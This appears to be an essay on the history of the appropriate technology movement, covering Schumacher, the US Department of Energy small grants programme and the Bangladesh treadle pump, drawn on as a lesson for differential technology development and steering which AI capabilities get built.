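# What the appropriate technology movement teaches about steering which AI capabilities get built

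## The appropriate technology movement and differential technology development

Appropriate technology is technology chosen to suit its users' means and setting. It is typically small, cheap, labour-intensive and repairable in a local workshop. A movement to develop and spread it began in the 1960s, grew to more than a thousand organisations by the early 1980s, and then shrank. Its supporters thought that governments, aid agencies and companies were introducing the wrong machines, and that a deliberate effort could get better ones built and used.

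Differential technology development is a newer idea with a similar ambition. It means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. Its advocates have mostly had biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. In AI, they hope to bring forward safety-enhancing capabilities, which are abilities of AI systems, or tools for use on AI, whose main effect is to reduce harm. The appropriate technology movement has had half a century to succeed or fail, so it offers evidence about this sort of effort that differential technology development cannot yet provide.

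### Schumacher's case against capital-intensive aid

E. F. Schumacher (1911–77), the movement's founder, was a German-born economist who spent twenty years at the National Coal Board, the state company that ran Britain's mines. Leonard (2022), in *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*, describes how Schumacher helped to mechanise British pits at work while arguing in his own time against sending heavy machinery to poor countries. His doubts grew stronger in 1955, when he spent three months in Burma as a United Nations consultant reviewing a development plan written by American engineers and economists. Visits to India in 1961 and 1962 led him to turn these doubts into a proposal.

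Aid in those years was based on the hope that modern factories, dams and railways would start growth that spread to everyone else. Schumacher's first objection was that Western machinery was a poor fit for a country like India. It replaces workers with capital because workers in the West are scarce and expensive, whereas India had millions of people short of work and very little capital.

He also objected that the modern sector damaged the economy outside it. New transport links exposed provincial towns to cheap goods from distant factories, and local workshops could not match the prices. People who lost their livelihoods moved to the cities, where the factories needed few workers. According to Varma's *E. F. Schumacher* (2003), Schumacher called this a "process of mutual poisoning", in which city industry ruins the rural economy and mass migration from the countryside then makes the city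 unmanageable.

Schumacher sorted technologies by the cost of equipping one workplace. He called traditional village methods "£1-technology" and modern Western industry "£1,000-technology", and placed the intermediate technology he wanted between them, at about £100. The figures are labels more than estimates, but they illustrate the effect on jobs, since £1 million equips a thousand workers at the Western price and ten thousand at the intermediate one. Varma puts intermediate technology close to midway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale, but the exact midpoint is about £32, so Schumacher's figure leans towards the modern end. That fits his disagreement with Gandhi. Schumacher otherwise admired Gandhi's village economics, but he did not think India's existing village tools were productive enough to lift anyone out of poverty.

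In 1964 Schumacher presented the idea to a conference of development economists in Cambridge, where it was poorly received. Nicholas Kaldor, a colleague from the war years, accused him of wasting capital and promoting goods that could not compete. The dispute depends on output per pound of capital. If ten £100 workplaces together produce as much as one £1,000 workplace, the country loses no output by choosing the cheaper ones, and nine more people have work. If the ten produce less, the country loses output and some of the savings that would have paid for later investment. Schumacher's point that employing idle workers costs society almost nothing does not settle the dispute, because whether the cheaper workplaces produce as much depends on the product and the machine.

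Many of the Indian and African delegates were dismissive too, and asked for the most advanced technology they could get. Forty years later, Varma makes the same complaint. He argues that Indian farmers, even those who admire Gandhi, are trying hard to acquire modern equipment, and that advising poor countries not to want what rich ones have is "nothing more than an ethnocentric view". This seems right as a reply to anyone who prescribes small machines for everybody, but it has less force against someone who only adds a £100 machine to what people can buy, which is roughly what Schumacher's organisation set out to do.

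### The Intermediate Technology Development Group

In May 1965 Schumacher, his Coal Board assistant George McRobie and Julia Porter of the African Development Trust gathered about twenty volunteers to act on these ideas. This led to the Intermediate Technology Development Group, which some accounts date to 1966 and which is now the charity Practical Action. The group started with very little money. That spring Schumacher had asked Porter whether an organisation could support him if he left his job, and she said it could not. He stayed at the Coal Board until 1970.

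The group's first substantial product was a catalogue, *Tools for Progress*, published in 1967 after a year of research. It listed equipment under twelve headings, from agriculture to water supply, and named a British supplier for every item it illustrated. Readers could order a rice huller, a hand-operated mat-making loom for one person, or an animal-drawn bar that served as a plough, harrow or hoe. Leonard points out that the contents were far from ecologically pure. Imperial Chemical Industries offered artificial fertiliser, Shell took a full page for its pesticides, and one firm sold greenhouse smoke-bombs containing DDT.

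A catalogue helps when suitable tools exist but buyers do not know where to find them. Replies from abroad suggested that this was only part of the problem, so from 1968 the group recruited panels of unpaid experts to answer technical enquiries, first on building and water supply and later on agriculture, health and cooperatives. Sometimes the panels had to reply that nobody made the item requested.

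*Appropriate Measures*, an essay on the movement in the online magazine Real Life, describes Zambian egg producers who wanted an affordable supply of trays made from waste paper. The smallest plant on sale had to make a million trays a month to break even, but Zambia needed only about a million a year. The group designed a reasonably priced machine with a fraction of that output, which let producers expand as demand grew.

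The example is a little different from Schumacher's general argument, and in some ways better. The big plant's only fault was its size. Its makers had built it for markets larger than Zambia's, and no manufacturer had bothered to serve a market that small. The egg producers also knew what they wanted before any engineer arrived. Many other projects lacked that advantage. Real Life observes that in many of them, people from rich countries designed for the recipients without involving them.

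### Two streams and one disputed word

From the late 1960s the movement had two branches. One focused on poor countries and continued Schumacher's work on rural employment and poverty. It produced solar cookers, small farm and building equipment, and a refrigerator made of one clay pot inside another that needs no electricity. The other was in rich countries, above all the United States, where the energy crisis of the 1970s and the new environmental movement gave people different reasons to like small machines. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, which began in 1968, offered tools and information to readers who wanted to live self-sufficiently on the land. In 1976 Governor Jerry Brown created an Office of Appropriate Technology in California, and a National Center for Appropriate Technology opened in Butte, Montana, to work on saving energy in low-income communities. Schumacher's book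 *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) made him famous in this second branch.

An OECD directory listed 680 appropriate technology organisations in 1977, and by the early 1980s there were more than a thousand. These are impressive figures for a movement that began with twenty volunteers, but they don't show how many people used the tools or for how long. Competing explanations for the movement's later decline include Schumacher's death in 1977 and the market-minded politics of the 1980s.

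The two streams meant different things by their shared name. Varma writes that people in industrial countries understood alternative technology as technology that does not degrade the environment, while people in poor countries understood it as technology that gives ordinary people work. A technology can easily meet one definition but not the other. For example, a diesel-powered workshop with fifty employees provides jobs but pollutes the air, and a solar farm provides clean power but employs hardly anyone.

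Some critics took "intermediate" technology to mean second-rate technology, so participants at a conference the group hosted in 1968 moved to "appropriate" instead. The new word avoided the insult but was vaguer. *Technology Choice* (Willoughby, 1990), a book-length study of the movement, found that it had never produced an authoritative statement of what it stood for and that any consensus was "only latent and imperfect".

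Some supporters of appropriate technology defined it by specific characteristics, such as being small or cheap. Willoughby objects to this, drawing on work by A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on digesters, tanks that turn cattle dung into gas. Where a few landowners held most of the land in the traditional way, small digesters widened the gap between them and poor peasants. Larger digesters that groups of peasants owned and ran together would have helped the poor more, but a definition requiring smallness would have ruled them out.

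Willoughby prefers to define appropriate technologies by a general principle, as those "tailored to fit" the social, psychological and physical conditions of a particular place and time. He uses the capitalized term, Appropriate Technology, for the practice of tailoring more than for any list of tools. This definition handles the digesters well. He says it is stipulative, meaning that he proposes it and does not claim that the movement used it. It also has a drawback that he does not dwell on. If a tool counts as appropriate only when it fits, then a tool that villagers abandon was never appropriate, and no number of abandoned tools could count against the idea. To learn from the movement's record, one has to look at what its supporters promoted under the name, including the failures.

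### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the newer term in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that a ban will probably leak if the technology is feasible and commercially attractive and many independent powers could develop it. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Societies do have some power over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their sequence. Bostrom therefore recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", with special attention to beneficial ones that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many powers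 could develop offensive uses.

He restated this as a principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI far more capable than people. There he emphasized technologies that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, then adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. They ask policymakers to look across a portfolio of technologies for cases where one reduces the risk from another, and to adjust the relative timing of the two. They offer this as one perspective among several, not as a substitute for wider governance. The label has been about as unstable as "intermediate technology" was. *Differential technology development* first presented the idea as a "responsible innovation principle", a later revision called it only a "consideration",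 and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), renamed it.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if everything feasible is eventually built. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, gives a historical example in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. People invented vaccines after they had learned to cross oceans, but nothing about vaccines required that order. He argues that if vaccines had come first, the Americas could have escaped the huge epidemics that followed European contact. Both technologies would still exist today, and many more people would have lived.

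Sandbrink and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies into three kinds, according to how they act on the danger.

Safety technologies modify the risky technology. For example, the permissive action link, introduced in the 1960s, is a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies reduce the harm a risky technology can do without changing it. Sandberg cites seat belts and airbags, but both are parts of the car, so vaccines are a clearer example. They reduce the number of people who fall ill while leaving the pathogen as dangerous as before. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. Sandberg regards the application to AI as very clear. Disaster seems likely to him if powerful systems arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe, so he argues that work on safety methods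 should move faster than work on raw capability.

Others find it harder to tell which technologies to favour. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives several difficult cases in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme warned that a missile shield, though it sounds defensive, could leave a country safe from retaliation and so more tempted to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but many people would call surveillance a tool of tyranny. The paper also counted superintelligence as worth having early, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people now would class work on superintelligence that way, and he wonders whether opinion follows whatever danger people are talking about at the time.

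He still sees some content in the idea. For existing technologies the answer is often plain, and he gives flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as examples. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge, and those are what the term was supposed to help with. This ambiguity may do more harm than the ambiguity of "appropriate". A farmer usually discovers within a few seasons whether a plough suits the farm, even if its promoters defined their terms loosely. But the worth of a defence against a rare catastrophe may never become visible, so a funder who has misjudged it can go on misjudging it for years.

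### What the two efforts share

Supporters of both ideas believe that people can influence which technologies get built, and that the market alone will neglect some good ones. In both, a fairly small group chooses technologies to favour and tries to bring them into use through research, funding and persuasion. They differ on what makes a technology worth favouring. Schumacher wanted machines that suited the people who used them, whereas advocates of differential technology development want lower risk, often for people who will never use the technology. An egg producer benefits directly from buying a tray machine of the right size, but a company has much less reason to pay for a precaution that mostly protects strangers, unless a law, an insurer or a worried customer gives it one. The same technology can also succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Varma complains that solar and wind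 power developed as large, centralised businesses controlled by big companies, which is a failure by Schumacher's standard. Sandberg treats clean energy as a model of a successful substitute, with little regard to who owns the turbines. The movement's history is therefore a better guide to how favoured technologies get funded and adopted than to which technologies deserve favour.

Three questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a village pump and an AI training method. The first is who paid for the work and what happened when that money ran out. Sandberg notes that a single willing funder can start a protective project even if every other funder misjudges it, but starting a project costs less than sustaining it. The second is whether the technology achieved sustained use, meaning that the intended users kept using it after delivery. A programme can hand out many units that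 mostly go unused. The third is whether there was market pull, meaning demand from paying users that would sustain the technology after its promoters left. This matters because most favoured technologies have to displace an incumbent, the established product that people already buy.

The Zambian machine had little difficulty on this last point because nobody else sold a plant of its size. Permissive action links were paid for by a government, which also ordered their use. Even so, Sandberg reports, resentment in the military delayed their introduction for many years, and the officers in charge may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

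## The United States small grants programme, 1977 to 1984

By 1977 two federal agencies were funding the American branch of the movement. The Community Services Administration, an anti-poverty agency, paid for the National Center for Appropriate Technology in Butte, Montana. The Department of Energy ran the Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program, which paid inventors, small firms and community groups to develop their own small energy systems. The center and the grants program both depended on federal money from the start, which left them vulnerable to the budget cuts of 1981.

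The Center (NCAT) came first. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the anti-poverty agency had a large budget for insulating poor people's homes but knew little about which methods suited them. NCAT credits Jerry Plunkett with persuading Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana to back a national centre to find out. Plunkett was also developing an institute in Butte for magnetohydrodynamics, a high-technology way of getting energy from coal. That is probably why NCAT, which worked on small technology, was based in Butte too.

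Rain (1976), a magazine that helped hold the American movement together, reported in July that Congress had approved $3 million to start the Center. Some supporters already disliked the plan, including a consortium of New England groups that wanted the money to go to regional research networks, which they expected to cost less and to know local conditions better, but the Center got the money. *Tilters with Windmills*, Decker's (1988) doctoral thesis on the movement, credits the Carter administration with creating the Center, but Congress had approved the money before Carter won the election. From 1977 to 1981 the Center paid for 370 demonstration projects and held more than fifty workshops.

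Congress created the Small Grants Program in June 1977, in section 112 of *Public Law 95-39* (1977). The section called for energy systems that were small, cheap, durable, simple to run and suited to local needs, and capped support at $50,000 per recipient over two years. The same law authorised $7.5 million for the grants, compared with $81 million for turning coal into liquid fuel and $88 million for solar heating and cooling. The department started with less than that for the grants, and Johnson (1978), writing in *Rain*, listed $3 million for them in a budget that included $1,125 million for nuclear fission.

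Funding then grew quickly, to $12 million in 1981. By the end of the 1980 budget year the department had made more than 1,500 grants worth about $16 million, according to *Ineffective Management of the Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress. The average grant was therefore a little under $11,000.

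Some in the movement worried about relying on public money. *The Near Side of Utopia* (Greene, 1978) describes a panel discussion in Washington at which David Morris of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance said the movement was becoming "increasingly dependent on the public sector". Tim Lynch, an aide to a sympathetic congressman, replied that without a place inside government the movement's ideas would not stay under discussion for long. Three years later, Morris's worry looked better founded than Lynch's.

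### From proposal to grant

The department first tried the programme in its western region, which covered California, Arizona, Nevada, Hawaii and the American territories in the Pacific. Rain's *D.O.E.-A.T. Grants Program* (1978) reported over a thousand proposals, asking for more than $21 million. California alone sent 842 and expected about $200,000, enough for some twenty projects, although the state's reviewers thought 85 to 100 deserved support. A few months later Rain (1978) reported that the department had raised California's share to $650,000, which would pay for nearly sixty.

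Congress had wanted the programme to reach people outside the national laboratories, large corporations and universities, and it did. Of the 809 Californian proposals that passed the first check, individuals sent in 44.5 per cent, small businesses 32 per cent, and colleges and universities about 4 per cent. Once the programme went national, it received more than 10,000 proposals a year for a little over 500 grants, so a lot depended on how officials chose among the proposals.

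Under rules the department issued in February 1980, an applicant could ask for up to $10,000 to work out an idea, or up to $50,000 to develop a device or demonstrate one under working conditions (Code of Federal Regulations, *Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program*, 1980). The department split the money among ten regions, two-thirds by population and one-third by the number of complete proposals each region received per head.

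Each proposal then went through four steps. First, staff checked that it was complete. Next, technical reviewers, usually working under contract, judged whether the device could work, whether the result was measurable and whether the requested sum would cover the job. Then a panel from the applicant's state considered local matters, such as the community's energy needs and the use of local labour and materials. The panel also judged how new the idea was and how likely the result was to be sold or used. Finally, department staff ranked the proposals, and a regional official chose from the ranking, aiming for a good spread of places, technologies and applicants.

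The review process was extensive for an $11,000 grant. Rain complained that its region had $144,500 to run the programme and only about $300,000 to give away. Lee Johnson, one of the paid evaluators, went further in Rain (1978) and asked whether the department might do just as well by awarding grants at random. If random grants succeeded as often as reviewed ones, he argued, the department should dismiss the reviewers, himself included, and spend the savings on more projects.

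The department could have tested whether the four review steps added anything by setting aside a few dozen grants for a lottery. Instead, its evaluators compared funded projects with one another. ESG's *Midwest Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program*, a review of 84 projects, rated 23 per cent superior, 55 per cent average and 23 per cent poor. Those percentages can't show whether the steps helped, because there was no group of unreviewed projects for comparison. Some of the rejected proposals may have been good, since one regional office passed 150 of its unfunded proposals to other programmes, which funded about 35.

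ESG found that awards above $40,000 produced fewer superior projects, and that colleges and universities had fewer highly ranked projects than any other kind of grantee. Rain had proposed in 1978 to halve the maximum grant, partly so that universities and research firms would not bother to apply. These findings support Rain's proposal only modestly, because the rankings were subjective, as ESG acknowledged.

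### The 1981 audit

GAO's auditors visited six of the ten regional offices and published their findings in September 1981. They thought the programme was worthwhile. Earlier government studies had named a lack of venture capital and a lack of reliable technical information as the main obstacles to appropriate technology in the United States. The grants addressed the lack of capital, but the auditors complained mainly that the department had neglected technical information.

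Grantees were often individuals with nobody to call when a design went wrong, and some regional offices lacked the staff and money to help them. This was the auditors' weakest criticism, because they found no case of a grantee asking for help and failing to get it. They had a stronger case on spreading project results, which both the law and the department's own rules called for. Congress had named two organisations that could do this, the National Center and the Energy Extension Service (a federal advice service), but the auditors found no systematic use of either in the regions. The department's programme and the Center ran at the same time, with nearly the same name and purpose. The programme had hundreds of project results that the Center had the means to publish, but talks between the department and the Center about sharing results had produced nothing.

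Arizona State University used an $11,100 grant from the western pilot to develop a workshop in which people built their own solar collectors and learned to connect them to an existing hot-water system. The Energy Extension Service took up the design and received $600,000, 54 times the original grant, to run workshops from it, with participants paying for their materials. This happened because a second agency had a budget and a network ready, which the programme itself lacked. The audit presents the case as an isolated instance. It also falls short of market pull, because the government still paid for the workshops.

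The auditors' third criticism was that some state panels added their own criteria. One panel marked down alcohol fuel and solar hot water and favoured buildings designed to capture the sun's heat directly. In another state in 1980, the panel's added criteria kept 22 of the projects ranked highest under the department's criteria, including the top one, off the final list of 38. The department funded 20 projects from that list for $445,000, and at least four of them would not have been on it under the department's criteria alone.

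GAO treated this as a failure of management, and applicants who wrote their proposals to the published criteria had a fair grievance. But the reordering doesn't prove that the panels chose worse projects. Congress had asked for technologies suited to local communities, and the state panel was the only step in the process with much local knowledge. Someone would have had to follow up projects from both lists to say which ranking was better. The episode does show that a funder can write down what it wants to favour and still end up favouring something else, because the people who apply the criteria have their own views.

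### Twenty-two million barrels of oil

The department also commissioned Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California to estimate how much energy the grants would save. *An Analysis of the Energy Impacts of the DOE Appropriate Energy Technology* (Lucarelli, Kessel and colleagues, 1981) covers 57 of the 584 projects that the department funded in 1979. It estimates that $8 million of grants could save the equivalent of 22.5 million barrels of oil over the lifetimes of the equipment. That is about 36 cents of grant money a barrel.

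Lucarelli and colleagues counted both direct savings, the fossil fuel that the funded equipment would displace, and indirect savings, the fuel that copies other people built or bought would displace. They normally credited a project with indirect savings only if the system would pay for itself over its life and the grantee meant to sell it or show it to the public. They counted copies made within five years. Where nobody could guess how many there would be, they assumed that 1 per cent of the possible users would adopt the system each year. They therefore credited a New Mexico woodworker's solar lumber kiln, which some 300 others in the area could have used, with the savings from fifteen more kilns.

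A project in Marlin, Texas, shows how the two kinds of saving combine. The Chamber of Commerce received $11,400 to heat its office with hot water from an existing geothermal well. The system replaces 16 kilowatts of electric heating for five hours a day on 120 days a year. This saves 9,600 kilowatt-hours a year and 192,000 over twenty years, or 655 million Btu (a barrel of oil holds about 5.8 million). This is the direct saving, calculated from the engineers' design figures.

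The estimate of the indirect saving is more speculative. The system did not pay for itself at the Chamber's 600 hours of heating a year, so Lucarelli and colleagues tested it on an imaginary firm that needed 2,000 hours, and for that firm it did. They then assumed that new businesses would move to Marlin, near the well, and use the seven-eighths of its flow that the Chamber had left untapped, saving 15,288 million Btu, more than twenty times the direct saving. They called the arrival of these businesses "unpredictable" and, two sentences later, called the savings "reasonably certain of being achieved". Their summary of all 57 projects uses a lower figure of 4,586 million Btu, which is still seven times the direct saving.

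To estimate savings for the whole programme, they divided the sample's total savings by its total funding, which gave 2,855 barrels for every $1,000 of grants. Multiplying that by $8 million comes to 22.8 million barrels, although their summary gives 22.5 million. The projects varied so much that the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 million to 41.8 million barrels.

Even that range implies too much precision, because a confidence interval requires a random sample and this one wasn't random. The team had picked projects for a set of case studies, and the department asked for a programme-wide figure only after the work had begun. The team also left out one of the ten regions by mistake. Lucarelli and colleagues acknowledge these problems, writing that their method does not justify formal statistical inference and offering the result as an educated guess.

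The estimate's dependence on copying is a larger problem than the sampling. Direct savings make up only about 9 per cent of the total in the project-by-project figures. If nobody copied the projects, the estimated savings would fall from 22.5 million barrels to about 2 million, and the cost in grants would rise from 36 cents to about $4 a barrel. With a tenth of the expected copying, the savings would be about 4 million barrels.

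The indirect savings are also concentrated in two energy-saving projects, one in Louisiana on washing clothes and one in California on heating water, which account for roughly 70 per cent of the sample's total. The Louisiana project saved about 7.9 billion Btu directly, and the analysts credited it with another 5.8 trillion Btu from copies, over 700 times as much. The headline figure is therefore mostly a forecast of how many people would copy those two projects.

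Savings at $4 a barrel would still have been a bargain when oil cost more than $30, although grants were not the only cost. The Marlin Chamber of Commerce, for example, added $3,500 of its own. The estimate of 2 million barrels is also a lower bound. Lucarelli and colleagues thought their approach cautious, and they gave no credit for copies made after the fifth year or for early research that might pay off later. But the lower bound is uncertain, because more than half of the direct savings came from a single biomass project and most of the equipment was so new that they had to use design figures instead of years of fuel bills.

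Their findings about individual projects may be more useful than the total. Twenty of the 57 projects had failed or produced nothing they could assess for cost. Of the other 37, 19 paid for themselves against the fossil-fuel alternative. Wind projects did worst. Only one of ten succeeded, in the Virgin Islands, where electricity was very expensive. These small grants were separate from the federal wind research and tax credits of the same years. Only 15 of the 57 projects showed any potential for copying.

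The projects that paid off tended to demonstrate or test equipment already on the market. Only one, an improved way of harvesting firewood, promised a major advance in design. State reviewers, however, gave proposals credit for novelty. A programme aimed at quick fuel savings would have done better to look for sound products that few people had seen working. Lucarelli and colleagues resisted that conclusion because Congress had also asked for research and education. They argued, reasonably, that nobody could have identified the successful projects among 10,000 proposals in advance.

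That argument for making many small grants is sound as long as somebody follows up on the successful ones. The programme had no good way to do this. One-year grants were often too short to take a prototype to the point of mass marketing, and grantees could win more money only by competing again under the same $50,000 limit. In February 1981, months before the programme ended, Lucarelli and colleagues recommended requiring every applicant to include a plan for getting the system copied, and adding a second round of funding for the most promising projects.

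### After the grants stopped

The Reagan administration's budget for 1982 had no money for the Small Grants Program. Congress was willing to keep a few million dollars for it, but the appropriations committees wanted the money spent on monitoring existing grants and publicising successful ones. There would be no new awards after 1981. GAO's report, which advised on how to select projects better, came out during this budget debate.

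The National Center fared worse. The administration abolished its sponsor, the Community Services Administration, and the Center's staff dropped from over 100 to five. Politics plainly ended these budgets, and the later comparison of cases considers whether it also ended the wider movement. A grantee with a paying customer could carry on without federal money, but the Center had been giving its services to poor communities that would never be able to pay for them.

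The Department of Energy had thousands of finished and unfinished project reports from the grants, and the new administration spoke favourably of "technology transfer". In 1983 the department rescued the Center by hiring it to assess 2,200 final reports, advise grantees who were still developing their projects, and turn the most useful results into 13 publications. The department thus bought the service its auditors had wanted, from the organisation Congress had suggested, but by then there were no new grantees to benefit. The Center says that more than 500,000 copies of the publications went into use. That is a respectable number for pamphlets on saving energy, but it measures readership at best, not how many people built or kept anything.

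Around the same time, the department paid Portfolio Associates to analyse possible markets for the projects, and what buyers in each would need, for *Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program*. The contract dates from 1983, two years after the last awards. A market study would have helped the selection panels far more in 1979, when they were guessing at each applicant's chances of making sales.

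Washington State Energy Office's *Appropriate technology small grants program in Washington State*, an evaluation of that state's 94 grants, gives the official closing date as 30 September 1984. The department's final national evaluation, Cardinal Management Associates' *Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program evaluation*, was meant to tell Congress how far the grants had stimulated the use of appropriate technologies in various markets, and what new products, businesses and jobs had resulted. Its abstract mentions case studies of 20 successful grants but gives no figure for commercial use. Twenty successes chosen from some 2,200 projects could not show whether the true saving was nearer 2 million barrels or 22 million, which would require counting how often ordinary projects were copied.

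The Center itself survived by providing a different service, free advice. From 1984 to 1994 it ran a telephone line on energy conservation and renewable energy, which answered more than 80,000 requests. A similar service for farmers who wanted to use fewer chemicals received funding from the Department of Agriculture in 1987 and came to handle about 30,000 inquiries a year. People evidently wanted the advice, but they didn't pay for it, so the Center still relied on government contracts, now from several agencies instead of one.

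The programme's rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, more than forty years after the last grant, including the $50,000 limit and instructions for choosing state reviewers. The Department of Energy was removing old rules that spring, including those for another grant scheme, which had paid for energy audits in schools and hospitals (Department of Energy, 2026). In May it proposed expiry dates for a long list of others (Department of Energy, *Zero Based Regulating*, 2026). The small grants rules are not on the list, apparently because the presidential order behind it covers regulations made under five named laws, and the 1977 act is not one of them.

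## The treadle pump in Bangladesh

The analysts of the American grants had to guess how many people would copy each project. In Bangladesh, many people did. Between 1980 and 2000, small workshops there sold more than a million treadle pumps, which are worked by foot and lift groundwater onto small fields. Farmers bought the pumps, and foreign donors paid to advertise them. In *Capacity Building for the Dissemination of Water and Irrigation Technologies*, an evaluation for the American aid agency, Downing (2000) judged that very few programmes of this sort had ever reached so many people. By then, small diesel engines from China were already displacing the pump.

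### How the pump works

The user stands on two bamboo poles, the treadles, and shifts weight from one to the other, as on a stair-climbing machine. Each treadle moves a plunger inside one of two upright metal cylinders, which share a pipe running down into a narrow well. A rising plunger lowers the pressure beneath it, and the atmosphere pushes groundwater up the pipe. When the plunger comes down, a one-way valve stops the water from running back, so the water slips past the plunger and spills out on the next upstroke. One cylinder fills while the other empties, which keeps the water in the pipe moving. In a pump with one cylinder, the water stops between strokes, and the user wastes effort getting it moving again.

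Air pressure can hold up a column of water only about ten metres high, and friction and small leaks bring the pump's practical limit down to 7 or 7.5 metres. Output drops well before that depth. *Pedaling out of Poverty*, a study from 2000 by Shah, Alam and colleagues of the pump in three countries, cites tests in which a person working at a comfortable rate raised 50 to 55 litres a minute from 3 metres but only 18 from 5 metres.

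The pump needs shallow groundwater, and Bangladesh, a river delta, has plenty. Heierli (2000) estimated in *Poverty Alleviation as a Business* that the pump could reach the water under almost 90 per cent of the country's farmland. Heierli coordinated Swiss aid in Bangladesh and India while Switzerland was paying for much of the pump's promotion, so he is well informed but not neutral.

The treadle pump also suits small plots. One pump waters about half an acre, which was all that many Bangladeshi farmers had. The cheapest diesel pump in the early 1980s cost about $500 and delivered far more water than half an acre could use. A 1980 evaluation of a Swiss project that trained diesel mechanics found that pump owners were becoming "water lords" who sold their surplus to poorer neighbours. Some of these neighbours eventually had to sell their land.

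A treadle pump relied on the family's labour instead. *Groundwater management in Bangladesh* (Qureshi, Ahmed and Krupnik, 2014) puts the water needs of dry-season rice at up to 11,500 cubic metres a hectare. At that upper figure, half an acre needs about 2,300 cubic metres, which takes more than 700 hours of treadling at the comfortable rate. Most people stop to rest after 30 or 40 minutes. Many owners grew vegetables instead, which gave a better return on the effort.

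### A pump for a sack of rice

Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer, designed the treadle pump around 1980 at Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service (RDRS), a charity in north-west Bangladesh. He began with the requirement that a small farmer be able to buy one for the value of a sack of rice. By 2000 the metal pump cost 180 to 300 taka ($4 to $6), which was what a farmer got for roughly 35 to 55 kilograms of unmilled rice. The well and its pipe cost another 800 to 1,000 taka, so the whole installation cost several sacks of rice.

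Accounts differ on who invented the treadle pump. *Pump Brings Water Revolution to Bangladesh* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) credits Narendra Nath Deb, a farmer who had the idea in the early 1970s. Heierli mentions a "Mr. Dev", a workshop owner from the same district and surely the same man, but writes that his cement pump did not really work and that the design in use is Barnes's. The accounts are compatible if Deb had the idea and Barnes made it practical. Deb had no patent but became moderately wealthy making pumps.

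RDRS sold the pump at half price and employed about 200 extension workers to promote it. By 1984 it was selling 7,000 a year, mostly in the north. *The Treadle Pump Story*, a 2000 case study by the Water and Sanitation Program, attributes the limited sales partly to a lack of production capacity. That seems wrong by the study's own figures, since the workshops could make 3,500 pump heads a month, six times what RDRS sold. The study's other explanation, that RDRS had no national sales network, is more convincing.

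### Selling it

International Development Enterprises (IDE), a non-profit organisation from Denver, supplied the network. Its founder, Paul Polak, thought that the appropriate technology movement had lacked entrepreneurs. IDE started in Bangladesh in 1984 with a different device, the rower pump, and about 200,000 Canadian dollars a year from the Canadian government. Two years later the Bangladesh Tobacco Company, which supplied equipment on credit to the farmers who grew for it, asked for treadle pumps as well. IDE installed 75 of each. After one season the farmers strongly preferred the treadle pump, which they found cheaper and easier to work. Polak recalls that IDE changed its mind even though both its vehicles carried pictures of rower pumps. The American grants programme could have used a few inexpensive trials like this one.

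At first IDE acted as a wholesaler. It bought pumps from private workshops, inspected every one, stamped its logo on those that passed and sold them to village shopkeepers, keeping a 10 per cent commission. It learned to avoid very small shops, which could not afford to hold stock, and very large ones, which had no reason to bother with such a cheap item. It also trained thousands of village well-drillers, because farmers blamed the pump when the fault was a leaky well. Everyone in the chain earned a little on each pump. According to Heierli, the manufacturer made less than 50 cents, the dealer about $3 and the driller $2 to $6.

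Two years into the project, market studies showed that most small farmers had never heard of the treadle pump. IDE hired a troupe of actors, who gave 200 open-air performances to audiences of about 5,000, and then made a feature film for about $25,000. In the film, a poor man who cannot afford his daughter's dowry buys a treadle pump on credit and becomes rich enough to pay it. Halfway through, the projectionist stopped the film for a commercial, and the audience could try the pumps.

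IDE did not subsidise the pump itself, apart from helping with installation at a few showcase sites. It also persuaded other charities to phase out their own subsidies, including free well-drilling, on the grounds that dealers can't compete with free goods and services. But donors still subsidised the market by paying for the advertising. Heierli defends this, arguing that no workshop would pay to advertise the pump because its rivals could copy it at once and sell it for less.

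Sales reached about 60,000 a year by 1989 and 130,000 to 150,000 in the early 1990s. Many sellers had nothing to do with IDE. In a 1993 survey cited by Shah and colleagues, nearly 70 per cent of the manufacturers interviewed had entered the business without outside support, because the pump was simple to make and easy to sell, which is good evidence of market pull.

IDE insisted on selling sturdy pumps while its competitors sold flimsy ones, and between 1988 and 1990 its affiliated dealers lost more than 40 per cent of their sales. It then offered three grades, and the cheapest, which lasted about two years, took half the market. Farmers had sensible reasons to buy it. Most of the installation cost was in the well, which they kept when the pump wore out, and those who hoped to own a diesel engine in two years' time had little use for a pump that lasted seven.

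In 1990 IDE withdrew from the two districts with its best sales, expecting demand to continue, but sales there fell sharply. The Water and Sanitation Program blames poor-quality pumps, but IDE had also just stopped wholesaling, and people still disagreed ten years later about which caused the drop. Either way, the drop suggests that the market still depended partly on IDE.

### What donors paid per pump

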